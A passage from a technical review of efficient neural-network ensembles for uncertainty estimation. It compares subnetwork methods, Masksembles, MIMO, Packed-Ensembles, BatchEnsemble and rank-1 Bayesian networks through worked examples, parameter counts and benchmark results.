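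Zhang and colleagues compared MC dropout with an ensemble of five separately trained networks, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The average MC dropout member was 71.3 per cent accurate, and 30 passes together reached 73.3 per cent. The separately trained networks averaged 72.7 per cent and together reached 76.7 per cent. MC dropout's weaker members account for 1.4 points of the 3.4-point gap between the ensembles, and its smaller gain from averaging accounts for the other 2.0. On CIFAR-10, the average members of both ensembles were 93.4 per cent accurate, so the whole 0.4-point gap came from the difference in gains from averaging.

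### Masks that do not overlap

To fix both weaknesses, Zhang and colleagues split a network into subnetworks that share no weights, a method they call orthogonal dropout. The simplest version randomly divides each layer's weights into five equal sets and trains each set separately as a member of the ensemble.

A more elaborate version chooses the weights for each member in turn:

1. Train a network on all the weights that no earlier member has taken.
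2. Give each weight a score, initially in proportion to its size, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to find the most useful 20 per cent of the original network's weights.
3. Keep those weights, train them further on their own, and then set them aside.
4. Repeat with the remaining weights until there are five members.

All five members also share a final classification layer with fixed random weights. The table gives the results on CIFAR-100. Inter-rater agreement measures how much the members agree, corrected for chance, and lower values mean more diversity.

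| Ensemble (ResNet-18, CIFAR-100) | Average member (%) | Ensemble (%) | Inter-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, 30 passes | 71.3 | 73.3 | 0.776 |
| Five random non-overlapping subnetworks | 71.4 | 75.1 | 0.655 |
| Five chosen subnetworks | 72.3 | 76.3 | 0.648 |
| Five chosen subnetworks, frozen final layer | 73.7 | 77.7 | 0.638 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 72.7 | 76.7 | 0.652 |
| Deep ensemble of five, frozen final layer | 74.1 | 77.8 | 0.645 |

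Random non-overlapping subnetworks were about as accurate individually as the MC dropout members, but as diverse as separately trained networks. An ensemble of five beat 30 dropout passes by 1.8 points. Choosing the weights and freezing the final layer improved the individual members and hardly changed their diversity.

The full method beat the ordinary deep ensemble by a point, but this lead came from the frozen final layer and disappeared when the deep ensemble had one too. The frozen layer may also explain a larger lead on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs with only about 6,000 training images, where the subnetworks reached 61.4 per cent and an ordinary deep ensemble 55.6. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pruning and the frozen layer both act as regularisers, which help most when data are scarce. On a much wider network, the Wide ResNet-28-10, the subnetworks matched a deep ensemble's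 accuracy on CIFAR-100 (82.8 against 82.7 per cent) but had a worse NLL (0.701 against 0.666).

A fifth of the weights can match a whole network, probably because a ResNet-18 has far more weights than CIFAR images require. Zhang and colleagues fitted ten subnetworks into one network and matched a deep ensemble of eight networks with frozen final layers. Subnetworks selected later had fewer weights to choose from and were usually less accurate.

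The method saves memory but needs more training than an ordinary ensemble. Each member takes 200 passes through the data before pruning, 20 to choose its weights and 200 afterwards, so five members take 2,100 passes, compared with 1,000 for five ordinary networks. Predictions still need five runs of the network. The members share no trained parameters, so their diversity is not evidence that members with shared weights can be diverse.

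### Masksembles

Durasov and colleagues looked for a middle course between random masks and separate networks. Masksembles uses a few fixed masks with an overlap that the user controls. Let k be the number of masks, u the number of units that each one keeps, and S a scale factor of at least 1. The masks for one layer come from three steps:

1. Write k lists of zeros, each u × S entries long.
2. In every list, change u randomly chosen entries to ones.
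3. Delete the positions where all the lists have a zero. Each remaining position becomes a unit in the layer, and each list becomes one member's mask.

For every training example, the method picks one of the masks at random and switches off the units that mask excludes. To make a prediction, it runs the network once per mask and averages the outputs.

A mask keeps any given position with probability 1/S. Substituting this for p in the formula for dropout gives the overlap between two masks:

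overlap ≈ 1/(2S − 1)

The expected width of the layer is uS × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^k]. With four masks (k = 4) of 100 units each (u = 100) and S = 2, the layer has about 188 units, and two masks share a third of the units they use between them. With S = 3, it has about 241 units and the overlap falls to a fifth. At S = 1 all masks are identical, so the ensemble is a single network, while a very large S gives almost separate networks.

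Masksembles thus has the same overlap as MC dropout with a dropout rate of 1 − 1/S, but it reuses a fixed set of masks. With four masks, each one applies to about a quarter of the training examples in every epoch, so the units it keeps can adapt to one another. As the number of masks grows, each one recurs less often and the method approaches MC dropout.

Masksembles can keep its members at full size by enlarging the network, or keep the network's size fixed by making the members smaller. Durasov and colleagues tried both. On CIFAR-10, using a Wide ResNet-16-4 with four masks, the best configuration matched a deep ensemble of four networks, with 92 per cent accuracy and an expected calibration error of 0.01. MC dropout reached 90 per cent accuracy and a single network 89 per cent. The Masksembles network was 2.3 times the size of a single network, compared with four times for the deep ensemble.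 It took 16 minutes to train, compared with 10 for a single network and 40 for the deep ensemble.

In the second approach, the members must divide a network of fixed size. On ImageNet, Durasov and colleagues kept a ResNet-50 at its normal size and varied how much the members overlapped.

| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Mask overlap | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.0 | 71 | 0.07 | 50 |
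| Masksembles | 0.7 | 72 | 0.03 | 55 |
| Masksembles | 0.3 | 71 | 0.02 | 60 |
| Masksembles | 0.2 | 70 | 0.02 | 70 |
| MC dropout | – | 69 | 0.03 | 80 |
| Deep ensemble of four | – | 74 | 0.02 | 200 |

Reducing the overlap between masks improved calibration but lowered accuracy, because each member had fewer units. The best Masksembles accuracy is two points below the deep ensemble's and only one point above the single network's, although Durasov and colleagues describe it as very close to the deep ensemble's. Masksembles still achieved most of the deep ensemble's gain in calibration with little extra training.

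Weak members reduced accuracy more in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. On Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Masksembles reached 50.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 56.3 per cent for a single network, although its ECE was much better, at 0.04 against 0.16. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.7 points more accurate than a single network.

### MIMO: several inputs and several answers in one pass

MC dropout and Masksembles run the network once per member. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, get all the members' predictions from one run, with a design they call MIMO, for multi-input multi-output. With three members it works like this:

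- In training, draw three images independently and stack them into a single input. The network processes them together and gives three predictions from three output layers, one for each image. The loss is the sum of the three NLLs.
- To predict, stack three copies of the new image, run the network once, and average the three predictions.

Only the first layer and the output layers have to grow, which raises the number of weights in a Wide ResNet-28-10 from 36.479 million to 36.492 million. The members share all the other layers, and no mask separates them.

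The subnetworks differ because they are trained on independent images. The second image holds no information about the label of the first, so its features are useless to the first output layer. Training therefore pushes the network to process the images separately. If all three output layers receive the same image instead, training does not push them to use different features. Havasi and colleagues tried this and found that the members gave nearly identical predictions on all test images.

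Havasi and colleagues tested whether MIMO's members are separate by changing one input image at a time and recording which of the Wide ResNet's 8,190 internal activations changed. Almost every activation responded to only one image, so the members used nearly disjoint parts of the network. On CIFAR-10, the members disagreed as much as independently trained networks did. In a small convolutional network, the members also lay in separate loss basins, although the test interpolated only the weights of the input and output layers because the members share the rest.

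The method came close to a deep ensemble on CIFAR-100:

| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy (%) | NLL | Prediction time (ms per image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.8 | 0.875 | 0.632 |
| One input, three output layers | 79.5 | 0.834 | 0.636 |
| MIMO, three members | 82.0 | 0.690 | 0.639 |
| Four separate half-width networks | 81.5 | 0.694 | 0.823 |
| Deep ensemble of four | 82.7 | 0.666 | 2.536 |

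MIMO achieved 2.2 points of the deep ensemble's 2.9-point gain with almost no extra prediction time. The benefit was smaller on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where MIMO reached 76.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.1 for a single network and 77.9 for the deep ensemble. The four half-width networks, which share no weights, came close to MIMO on CIFAR-100. This suggests that much of MIMO's benefit comes from dividing a large network into several small ones.

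Havasi and colleagues got better results by repeating each example within a batch, four times for CIFAR and twice for ImageNet. They say this makes training take about as much compute as training a deep ensemble, though prediction takes little.

MIMO fails when the network has too little spare capacity. Each member becomes less accurate as more are added, and the Wide ResNet ensemble performed best with two to four members. Stronger weight penalties, which limit how much of the network's capacity training can use, hurt MIMO more than a single network, and the harm grew with the number of members. Zhang and colleagues found that two members worked best in ResNets and even three did poorly in a ResNet-18. On Tiny ImageNet, their MIMO ensemble was 2.3 points less accurate than a single network.

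On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 lacked the capacity for even two independent members. Havasi and colleagues therefore gave both members the same training image with probability ρ and independent images otherwise. At ρ = 0 the members are fully independent, while near ρ = 1 they are highly correlated and the benefit of averaging disappears. With ρ = 0.6, two members reached 77.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.1 for a single network and 77.5 for a deep ensemble of four. The deep ensemble had a slightly better NLL, 0.877 against 0.887. Using the same images lets the members share features again, which gives up some of the independence that MIMO was meant to provide.

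### Packed-Ensembles

Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022), in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, give each ensemble member its own weights but make the members smaller. They run the members efficiently by using *grouped convolutions*. A normal convolutional layer connects every input channel to every output channel, while a grouped one divides the channels into groups and connects them only within each group. If every layer has one group per member, no information passes between groups, so the members are separate small networks that a processor can run as one.

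Three settings control the size. The number of members is k, α widens the whole layer, and γ divides each member's channels into further groups. If the original layer has C_in input channels, C_out output channels and filters of s × s weights, it has C_in × C_out × s² weights. Each member has αC_in/k input channels and αC_out/k output channels, so the packed layer has

k × (αC_in/k) × (αC_out/k) × s²/γ = [α²/(kγ)] × C_in × C_out × s²

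weights. A layer with 256 input and 256 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 589,824 weights. With k = 4, α = 2 and γ = 1, the packed layer has 512 channels, 128 for each member, and again 589,824 weights in total. Setting γ = 2 halves this to 294,912. At α = k and γ = 1 every member is a full-sized network, and the method becomes a deep ensemble.

The members see the same images in the same order, so they differ because they start from different random weights. Laurent and colleagues also tested other sources of randomness. Members with identical starting weights, identical batches and fully deterministic arithmetic stayed identical. Any one source of randomness, including small variations in the order of arithmetic operations, was often enough to make them diverse, and no combination was clearly best. This agrees with Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing the last bit of one weight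 makes networks diverge.

The table compares ensembles of four with a single network. For ImageNet, the relative number of weights follows from the formula.

| Data and network | Single (%) | Packed (%) | Deep ensemble (%) | Packed weights relative to single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.1 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78.3 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 80.3 | 83.9 | 82.5 | 1.00 |
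| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 79.2 | about 2.25 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50x4 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 | about 1 |

On CIFAR-100, the packed ResNet-50 slightly outperformed a deep ensemble while using only 16 per cent as many weights. The smaller ResNet-18 fell 1.8 points short, and Laurent and colleagues attribute this to the network having too little capacity to divide among subnetworks. The same limit appears on ImageNet, where a packed ResNet-50 gained only 0.1 points over a single network despite having more than twice as many weights. The larger ResNet-50x4 gained 1.1 points.

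Widening the members adds little accuracy once they are large enough. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, raising α from 2 to 4 quadrupled the number of weights but added 0.7 to 1.4 points of accuracy, depending on γ.

The packed ensemble's lead over the deep ensemble in the Wide ResNet row needs some caution, because Laurent and colleagues trained these networks with strong image mixing and softened labels, which both make predictions less confident. The deep ensemble's ECE was 0.229, worse than the single network's 0.156, and its NLL was 0.903, against 0.678 for the packed ensemble. Temperature scaling may remove much of that NLL gap by correcting the confidence, but it would not change the 1.4-point difference in accuracy.

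Packed members can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. Laurent and colleagues showed the ImageNet models photographs of textures and used each ensemble's JSD as its uncertainty score. The packed ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.882, compared with 0.834 for the deep ensemble. However, its accuracy on the distribution-shifted test set ImageNet-R was 23.8 per cent, compared with 24.9 per cent for the deep ensemble.

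### The same methods in other researchers' tests

Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so results from other groups are a useful check. The table gives each method's CIFAR-100 accuracy minus that of a single network of the same kind, in percentage points.

| Method | ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18, Laurent and colleagues | Wide ResNet-28-10, Laurent and colleagues |
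|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | +0.3 | – | – |
| Masksembles | +0.7 | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| MIMO | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Non-overlapping subnetworks | +4.7 | – | – |
| Packed-Ensembles | – | +1.3 | +3.6 |
| Deep ensemble | +3.7 | +3.1 | +2.2 |

The methods whose members have separate weights gained the most. Masksembles and MC dropout, whose members overlap, gained less than a point or lost accuracy. Some of this difference comes from how the researchers ran the baselines. Laurent and colleagues label their MIMO baseline ρ = 1. If this is the same ρ that Havasi and colleagues use, both members always received the same image in training, which Havasi and colleagues say removes the benefit of ensembling. They had reported a gain of 2.2 points for the same Wide ResNet with independent images. Their dropout baseline makes only one pass at prediction time, so it is not an MC dropout ensemble, but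 Zhang and colleagues copied its scores into their Wide ResNet comparison under the name MC dropout.

By 2026 these methods had a settled but modest reputation. Gillis and Trappenberg rate MC dropout and Masksembles as medium for both calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs, and deep ensembles as high for both. They base the two medium ratings on older evidence, a 2019 benchmark for MC dropout and the original paper for Masksembles. They also group MIMO with ensembles that share a network body and differ only in their output layers, and rate that group low to medium at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They infer that rating from the methods' structure, and it fits MIMO poorly because Havasi and colleagues found that its members use largely separate parts of the shared body. Gillis and Trappenberg still recommend MC dropout as a light option when resources are scarce, since it needs only a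 network already trained with dropout.

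## How a rank-1 perturbation ensemble works

*BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020) lets every member use all the shared weights but scales them differently for each member, whereas subnetwork methods give each member only part of a network. Each member has two vectors per layer, one that scales the layer's inputs and one that scales its outputs.

### One layer, taken apart

A linear layer with n inputs and m outputs multiplies its input x by an m by n matrix W. Member i of a BatchEnsemble uses the matrix

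W_i = W ∘ (s_i r_i^T)

where ∘ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The vector r_i has one number per input and s_i has one per output. Their product s_i r_i^T is an m by n matrix whose rows are all multiples of r_i, which is why its rank is one. In effect, the weight from input b to output a becomes the shared weight times the b-th number of r_i times the a-th number of s_i.

Take W = [1 2; 3 4], where the semicolon separates the rows, with r_1 = (1, −1) and s_1 = (2, 1). Then s_1 r_1^T = [2 −2; 1 −1], and member 1's matrix is W_1 = [2 −4; 3 −4]. For the input x = (5, 1), its output is (10 − 4, 15 − 4) = (6, 11). The same answer comes from W without ever building W_1:

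1. Scale the input: r_1 ∘ x = (5, −1).
2. Multiply by W: (5 − 2, 15 − 4) = (3, 11).
3. Scale the output: s_1 ∘ (3, 11) = (6, 11).

This works for any input, because every term in the sum for one output contains the same number from s_i, which can therefore come outside the sum. In general,

W_i x = s_i ∘ (W(r_i ∘ x))

For a 512 by 512 layer, building member i's weight matrix W_i takes 524,288 multiplications and memory for 262,144 more numbers, whereas scaling the input and output instead takes 1,024 multiplications per example.

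MC dropout fits the same formula, with its mask as r_i and with s_i all ones. But BatchEnsemble learns its vectors, and each member keeps its own. Notation varies between papers. Zamyatin and colleagues, for example, use r for the outputs and s for the inputs.

### Running all the members at once

To compute every member in one operation, stack one copy of the input per member as the rows of a matrix X. Stack the vectors r_i as the rows of R and the vectors s_i as the rows of S. The layer then computes

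Y = ((X ∘ R) W^T) ∘ S

The transpose appears only because the inputs are now rows. Adding a second member with r_2 = (−1, 1) and s_2 = (1, 1) to the example gives:

| Step | Row for member 1 | Row for member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (5, 1) | (5, 1) |
| After scaling by r_i | (5, −1) | (−5, 1) |
| After multiplying by W | (3, 11) | (−3, −11) |
| After scaling by s_i | (6, 11) | (−3, −11) |

After the activation function, Y becomes the next layer's X. Because the rows never mix, each member's signals stay separate up to the final predictions. To predict for B examples, Wen and colleagues repeat the batch k times and run the network once on Bk rows.

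They describe the scaling as the only extra computation compared with a single network. That is true when each example passes through one member, as in their training. When every member predicts on every example, the multiplication by W handles k times as many rows, so the amount of arithmetic is close to that of k separate networks. The method still saves memory, and it runs one large operation instead of k small ones.

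### Counting the parameters

An m by n layer with k members has mn + k(m + n) parameters, compared with kmn for separate networks. The table shows both counts for a 512 by 512 layer with four members and no biases.

| Ensemble | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 512 × 512 | 262,144 |
| Four separate networks | 4 × 262,144 | 1,048,576 |
| BatchEnsemble of four | 262,144 + 4 × (512 + 512) | 266,240 |

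BatchEnsemble needs 1.6 per cent more parameters than one network, and each further member adds 1,024. Some versions also give each member its own bias, one number per output, as *TabM* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko, 2024) does for tabular data. Each member then adds 1,536 parameters.

The overhead relative to W is k(1/m + 1/n), so it is larger in narrow layers. Blørstad and colleagues trained a ten-member BatchEnsemble with hidden layers of only 32 units on a dataset of speech sounds. It had 3,258 parameters, about two and a half times the 1,314 of their MC dropout network but far fewer than the deep ensemble's 13,140. In Zamyatin and colleagues' ResNet-18, four members raised the parameter count only from 11.17 to 11.22 million.

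### The loss and the batches

BatchEnsemble normally minimises the average of the members' separate losses, not the loss of their averaged prediction. If p_i is the probability that member i gives the right class, the two choices are

average of the losses = −(1/k) × (ln p_1 + … + ln p_k)

loss of the average = −ln[(p_1 + … + p_k)/k]

If the training loss is the average of the members' cross-entropy losses, each member's own gradient has a weight of 1/k. If it is the cross-entropy of their averaged prediction, the weight is p_i/(p_1 + … + p_k), where p_i is the probability member i gives the right class, so it depends on how well the other members do. In a two-member ensemble where A gives the right class a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1, A's gradient has a weight of 0.9 and B's only 0.1, although B has more room to improve.

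In *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors*, Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) trained a Bayesian version of BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10, using either the average of the members' losses or the loss of their average prediction. Both gave the same training results, but the average of the losses gave better test results for the ensemble and for its individual members. This agrees with Jeffares and colleagues' finding that networks trained on the error of their average generalise poorly.

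The next choice is which examples each member trains on. Wen and colleagues split each batch of 128 images among four members, so that each trained on 32. They went no lower because batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch, needs at least 32 images on CIFAR. Each member trains on only a quarter of the data in each pass, so they trained the ensemble for 375 passes, compared with 250 for a single network. Even then, each member trained on only as many images as a single network does in about 94 passes, although the shared weights were trained on the images from all 375. They add that giving the members different images can encourage diversity.

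Zamyatin and colleagues repeated each batch for all four members, so every member trained on all the data and each step processed four times as many rows. Dusenberry and colleagues also repeated the batch, but kept the total number of rows fixed to limit memory use, so adding members meant fewer distinct images per step. They suspect this is why their results improved up to eight members and got worse at 16.

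Gorishniy and colleagues give each member a different example at every step. When they gave all members the same batch instead, average performance over 46 tabular datasets fell only slightly.

### How the vectors start

The shared matrix W starts at random values, as in any network. If every vector entry started at 1, all members would start as the same network, and they would stay the same if they also trained on identical batches. People therefore choose each entry at random, either as +1 or −1 with equal probability or from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Dusenberry and colleagues explain that random vectors are roughly at right angles to each other, which should send the members in different directions as they train, while a mean of 1 keeps each member near the shared network.

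Members start much closer together with the normal start than with random signs. In a large layer, the expected cosine similarity between two members' weights is about 1/(1 + σ²)² for the normal start, which is 0.98 when σ is 0.1 and 0.64 when σ is 0.5. With random signs it is about zero, because a given weight is as likely to have opposite signs in two members as the same sign. But each weight has the same magnitude in every member, so these starting weights are less varied than those of separate networks.

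Studies initialise the vectors in different ways. Wen and colleagues used random signs and got enough diversity without an extra loss term to reward it. Zamyatin and colleagues used normally distributed starting values with σ = 0.5. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty estimation, use σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet, and copy the shared weights from an existing network. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested all three initialisations and gave each member its own batch-normalisation layers. Blørstad and colleagues tried exactly orthogonal vectors, but these did no better than random signs.

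Weight decay can apply to the shared weights W alone or to the average of the members' matrices, and Wen and colleagues found that both worked equally well. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), a study of industrial image classification, notes that the members' vectors can also have a lower learning rate than the shared weights.

### What a gradient step changes

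Let G_i be the gradient of member i's loss with respect to its own matrix W_i. The chain rule gives

gradient for W = (1/k) × the sum over all members of G_i ∘ (s_i r_i^T)

gradient for r_i = (1/k) × (G_i ∘ W)^T s_i

gradient for s_i = (1/k) × (G_i ∘ W) r_i

Every member contributes to the update of W, but only member i contributes to the updates of r_i and s_i. The other members affect those vectors only indirectly, by changing W.

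In the two-member example, suppose each member's first output is too high and its loss rises by 1 for each unit of that output. With the input (5, 1), both members have G_i = [5 1; 0 0]. Member 1 contributes [10 −2; 0 0] to the gradient for W and member 2 contributes [−5 1; 0 0], so the average is [2.5 −0.5; 0 0]. Training moves weights against the gradient, so member 1 alone would lower the top-left weight, while member 2 alone would raise it because r_2 reverses the sign of the first input. The members make the same error, but their corrections to W partly cancel. If all the vectors' entries are close to 1, the same error produces nearly the same correction from every member, and the corrections add up.

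In the 512 by 512 layer, the members share 262,144 trained weights, and each member also trains 1,024 numbers of its own. Gillis and Trappenberg argue that the gradient from the shared weights overwhelms the small differences between members and makes them nearly identical. This is plausible, but the study they cite for the near-identical members, by Zamyatin and colleagues, compared finished networks and did not measure gradients during training.

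### Convolutions and recurrent layers

In a convolutional layer, BatchEnsemble gives each member one number per input channel and one per output channel. For each pair of channels, the product of the two numbers multiplies every weight in the filter connecting them. A member can therefore make a filter stronger or weaker, or reverse its sign, but it cannot change the filter's pattern. A layer with 3 by 3 filters, 512 input channels and 512 output channels has 2,359,296 shared weights, and each member adds only 1,024.

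Zamyatin and colleagues tested a version that does change each filter's pattern. It gives each member two vectors of length three for every filter and multiplies the filter's entries by their rank-1 product. Each member therefore needs six numbers per filter, or 1,572,864 in the same layer. Four members would need 8.65 million parameters, including the shared weights, which is nearly as many as the 9.44 million in four separate layers.

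| ResNet-18, four members | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 JSD | Corrupted CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, scaled channels | 93.8 | 0.002 | 54.7 | 0.008 |
| BatchEnsemble, scaled filter entries | 93.1 | 0.010 | 52.1 | 0.039 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2 | 0.037 | 57.5 | 0.176 |

Scaling the filter entries made the members differ about five times as much, but their JSD was still about a quarter of the deep ensemble's, and accuracy fell. Zamyatin and colleagues suggest the change mostly made each member less certain, which raises aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty. So scaling channels remains the usual method, and it preserves the memory savings.

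The construction also works for sequences. Blørstad and colleagues built it into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that processes a time series step by step and uses three weight matrices to control what it keeps in memory. Each member has its own vectors for all three matrices and reuses them at every time step. Each member also has its own memory, so a difference between members at one step can affect all later steps.

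### Rank-1 Bayesian networks

A standard Bayesian neural network learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters. It is also hard to train well. In tests by Dusenberry and colleagues, one reached 77.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.8 per cent for an ordinary network of the same design. They therefore kept W as a single set of values and learned distributions only for the vectors r and s.

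Each entry of a vector has a centre and a spread, and each pass through the network draws a new value. Training minimises

expected NLL over the draws + KL(r) + KL(s) + weight decay on W

The KL terms measure how far the learned distributions are from a *prior*, a distribution chosen before training and here usually centred on 1. They are zero when the two match. Dusenberry and colleagues start the spreads close to zero and phase in the KL terms over the first two thirds of training, so that the network initially trains much like an ordinary one.

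Rank-1 Bayesian neural networks use four distributions per vector, each with its own centres and spreads. Each distribution corresponds to a BatchEnsemble member, and setting every spread to zero gives BatchEnsemble itself. In a 512 by 512 layer, four members need 262,144 + 4 × 2 × 1,024 = 270,336 parameters, compared with 524,288 for a standard Bayesian layer. The members can still only rescale the shared weights. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts this with its own design, which has no fixed matrix and builds the weights by multiplying two thin random matrices.

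Dusenberry and colleagues tried Gaussian distributions and Cauchy distributions, which produce extreme values more often. The table shows their results for a Wide ResNet-28-10.

| Method | Predictions averaged | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 NLL | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 96.0 | 0.159 | 79.8 | 0.875 | 36.5 |
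| BatchEnsemble | 4 | 96.2 | 0.143 | 81.5 | 0.734 | 36.6 |
| Rank-1 Bayesian, Gaussian | 4 | 96.3 | 0.128 | 81.3 | 0.692 | 36.6 |
| Rank-1 Bayesian, Cauchy | 16 | 96.5 | 0.120 | 82.4 | 0.689 | 36.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 4 | 96.6 | 0.114 | 82.7 | 0.666 | 146 |

The Gaussian version has about the same accuracy as BatchEnsemble but a better NLL. The Cauchy version comes close to the deep ensemble in accuracy with a quarter of the parameters, but it averages four draws from each member, so it makes four times as many predictions as the other ensembles. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the Cauchy version was the most accurate, at 57.8 per cent, compared with 54.1 per cent for both BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble.

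The gains were not universal. On ImageNet, the Gaussian version raised a ResNet-50's accuracy to 77.3 per cent, against 76.5 for BatchEnsemble and 77.5 for a deep ensemble. When predicting hospital deaths from patient records, it had a slightly better NLL than BatchEnsemble, at 0.209 against 0.215, but was no better at ranking patients by risk.

Dusenberry and colleagues also measured the rate at which members disagreed, divided by their error rate, at successive points near the end of training. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rank-1 Bayesian members disagreed more than BatchEnsemble members at the same or better accuracy. They suggest that several BatchEnsemble members can end up in the same low-loss region and compute nearly the same function, and that learning a distribution around each member counteracts this. Some of the extra disagreement may be noise, since every prediction uses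 a fresh random draw. Their comparison left out deep ensembles, so it does not show how much the random vectors narrow the diversity gap between BatchEnsemble and deep ensembles.

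## Whether rank-1 perturbations limit how much members can differ

Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the similarity of BatchEnsemble members to the rank-1 perturbation itself. They prove that members sharing one matrix can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings available to separate networks, and they report that a small BatchEnsemble trained on handwritten digits had nearly identical members. The proof is sound, but it may not explain the experiment, because other BatchEnsembles with the same structure have members that differ a great deal, depending on how the vectors are initialized and what each member trains on.

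### What the members cannot do

Take two members of one layer and divide the first matrix by the second, entry by entry. In member i, the weight from input b to output a is W_ab × (s_i)_a × (r_i)_b, so the shared weight cancels:

(W_1)_ab / (W_2)_ab = [(s_1)_a / (s_2)_a] × [(r_1)_b / (r_2)_b]

Each ratio is the product of a number that depends only on the output and a number that depends only on the input. The matrix of ratios therefore has rank one if no entry of W or the vectors is zero. The weights of two separately trained networks are not restricted in this way.

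In the earlier two-member example, W = [1 2; 3 4] gave W_1 = [2 −4; 3 −4] and W_2 = [−1 2; −3 4]. Dividing W_1 by W_2 elementwise gives [−2 −2; −1 −1], which has rank one because the second row is half the first. Doubling the bottom-right weight of W_1, from −4 to −8, changes the ratios to [−2 −2; −1 −2], which has determinant 2 and so has rank two. No choice of W and vectors produces this pair. Relative to another member, a BatchEnsemble member can double every weight leaving one input, or every weight entering one output, but it cannot double only one weight.

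Counting the free dimensions shows how strong the restriction is. The layer has mn + k(m + n) parameters, but some of them are redundant. Doubling r_i and halving s_i changes nothing, and W can absorb the first member's vectors. Removing these duplicates leaves

mn + (k − 1)(m + n − 1)

free dimensions, against kmn for separate networks. A 512 by 512 layer with four members has 262,144 + 3 × 1,023 = 265,213 free dimensions, and four separate layers have 1,048,576. A set with fewer dimensions than the space around it has *measure zero*, in the way that a flat sheet has area but no volume. If someone drew four weight matrices at random, the probability that a BatchEnsemble could reproduce them exactly would be zero.

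### The MNIST test

Zamyatin and colleagues then looked for the effect in trained networks. They chose a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 ReLU units, because in convolutional networks BatchEnsemble only rescales whole channels, which might hide or create diversity. They trained a four-member BatchEnsemble and a four-member deep ensemble on MNIST for up to 75 passes through the data, stopping early if validation accuracy stalled. They trained every BatchEnsemble member on all the training images. The parameter formula gives each member about 1,000 parameters of its own, alongside about 53,000 shared weights.

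They measured disagreement between members on MNIST test digits, corrupted digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They also computed each member's full weight matrices and compared them by cosine similarity. BatchEnsemble members disagreed on almost no images in any of the three sets, and their weights had a cosine similarity close to 1. One member differed slightly from the other three on the corrupted digits and the clothing. The deep ensemble's members disagreed substantially and had dissimilar weights.

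The members' agreement on clothing images is the most informative result. Accurate classifiers rarely disagree on ordinary digits because they are nearly always right, but a picture of a shoe has no correct digit, so accuracy cannot explain why the members agreed.

The weight similarity is harder to reconcile with the proof. The starting vectors that Zamyatin and colleagues describe give two members an expected cosine similarity of 0.64 before training, but the study reports only the similarity after training. If the networks started near 0.64 and finished near 1, training made the members more similar, and the rank-1 structure cannot be the reason, since it allowed the more varied weights they started with.

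### Few free dimensions can still give different functions

Members restricted to a small set of weights can still make very different predictions. Suppose that two members of a two-class network are identical except that one's last-layer weights are the negative of the other's. The ratio between the two weight matrices is −1 in every entry, which is a rank-1 pattern, so a BatchEnsemble can contain both members. Leaving aside biases and ties, they predict opposite classes for every input. If one is accurate, though, the other is very inaccurate. Counting the dimensions of the reachable weights does not show whether members can differ while all of them stay accurate, which is the question that matters in practice.

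Dusenberry and colleagues start from the opposite premise to Zamyatin and colleagues. They cite Li and colleagues (2018), who found that popular architectures have an "intrinsic" dimension of only hundreds to a few thousand, and conclude that a low-dimensional family of weights can hold diverse and accurate networks. By that standard, a BatchEnsemble member has enough freedom, since it has 1,024 parameters of its own in a single 512 by 512 layer. The rank-1 Bayesian networks of Dusenberry and colleagues perturb the shared weights in the same rank-1 form as BatchEnsemble, yet their members disagreed more.

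The most direct evidence comes from a different use of the method. Wen and colleagues applied BatchEnsemble to *lifelong learning*, in which a network learns a series of tasks in turn without going back to the earlier data. Ordinary networks tend to forget the earlier tasks. BatchEnsemble avoids this by giving each task its own member:

1. Train the shared matrix W and the first member's vectors on the first task.
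2. Freeze W.
3. For each later task, train only a new pair of vectors per layer, together with a new final layer for that task's classes.

They divided the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks and those of ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes each. On CIFAR-100, their method was about as accurate as progressive neural networks, which add new units for every task, and used one-fiftieth of the memory. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 grew from 25 million to 30 million parameters over the 100 tasks, or about 50,000 per task. This network was consistently more accurate than one of equal size that retrained only its batch-normalisation parameters for each task.

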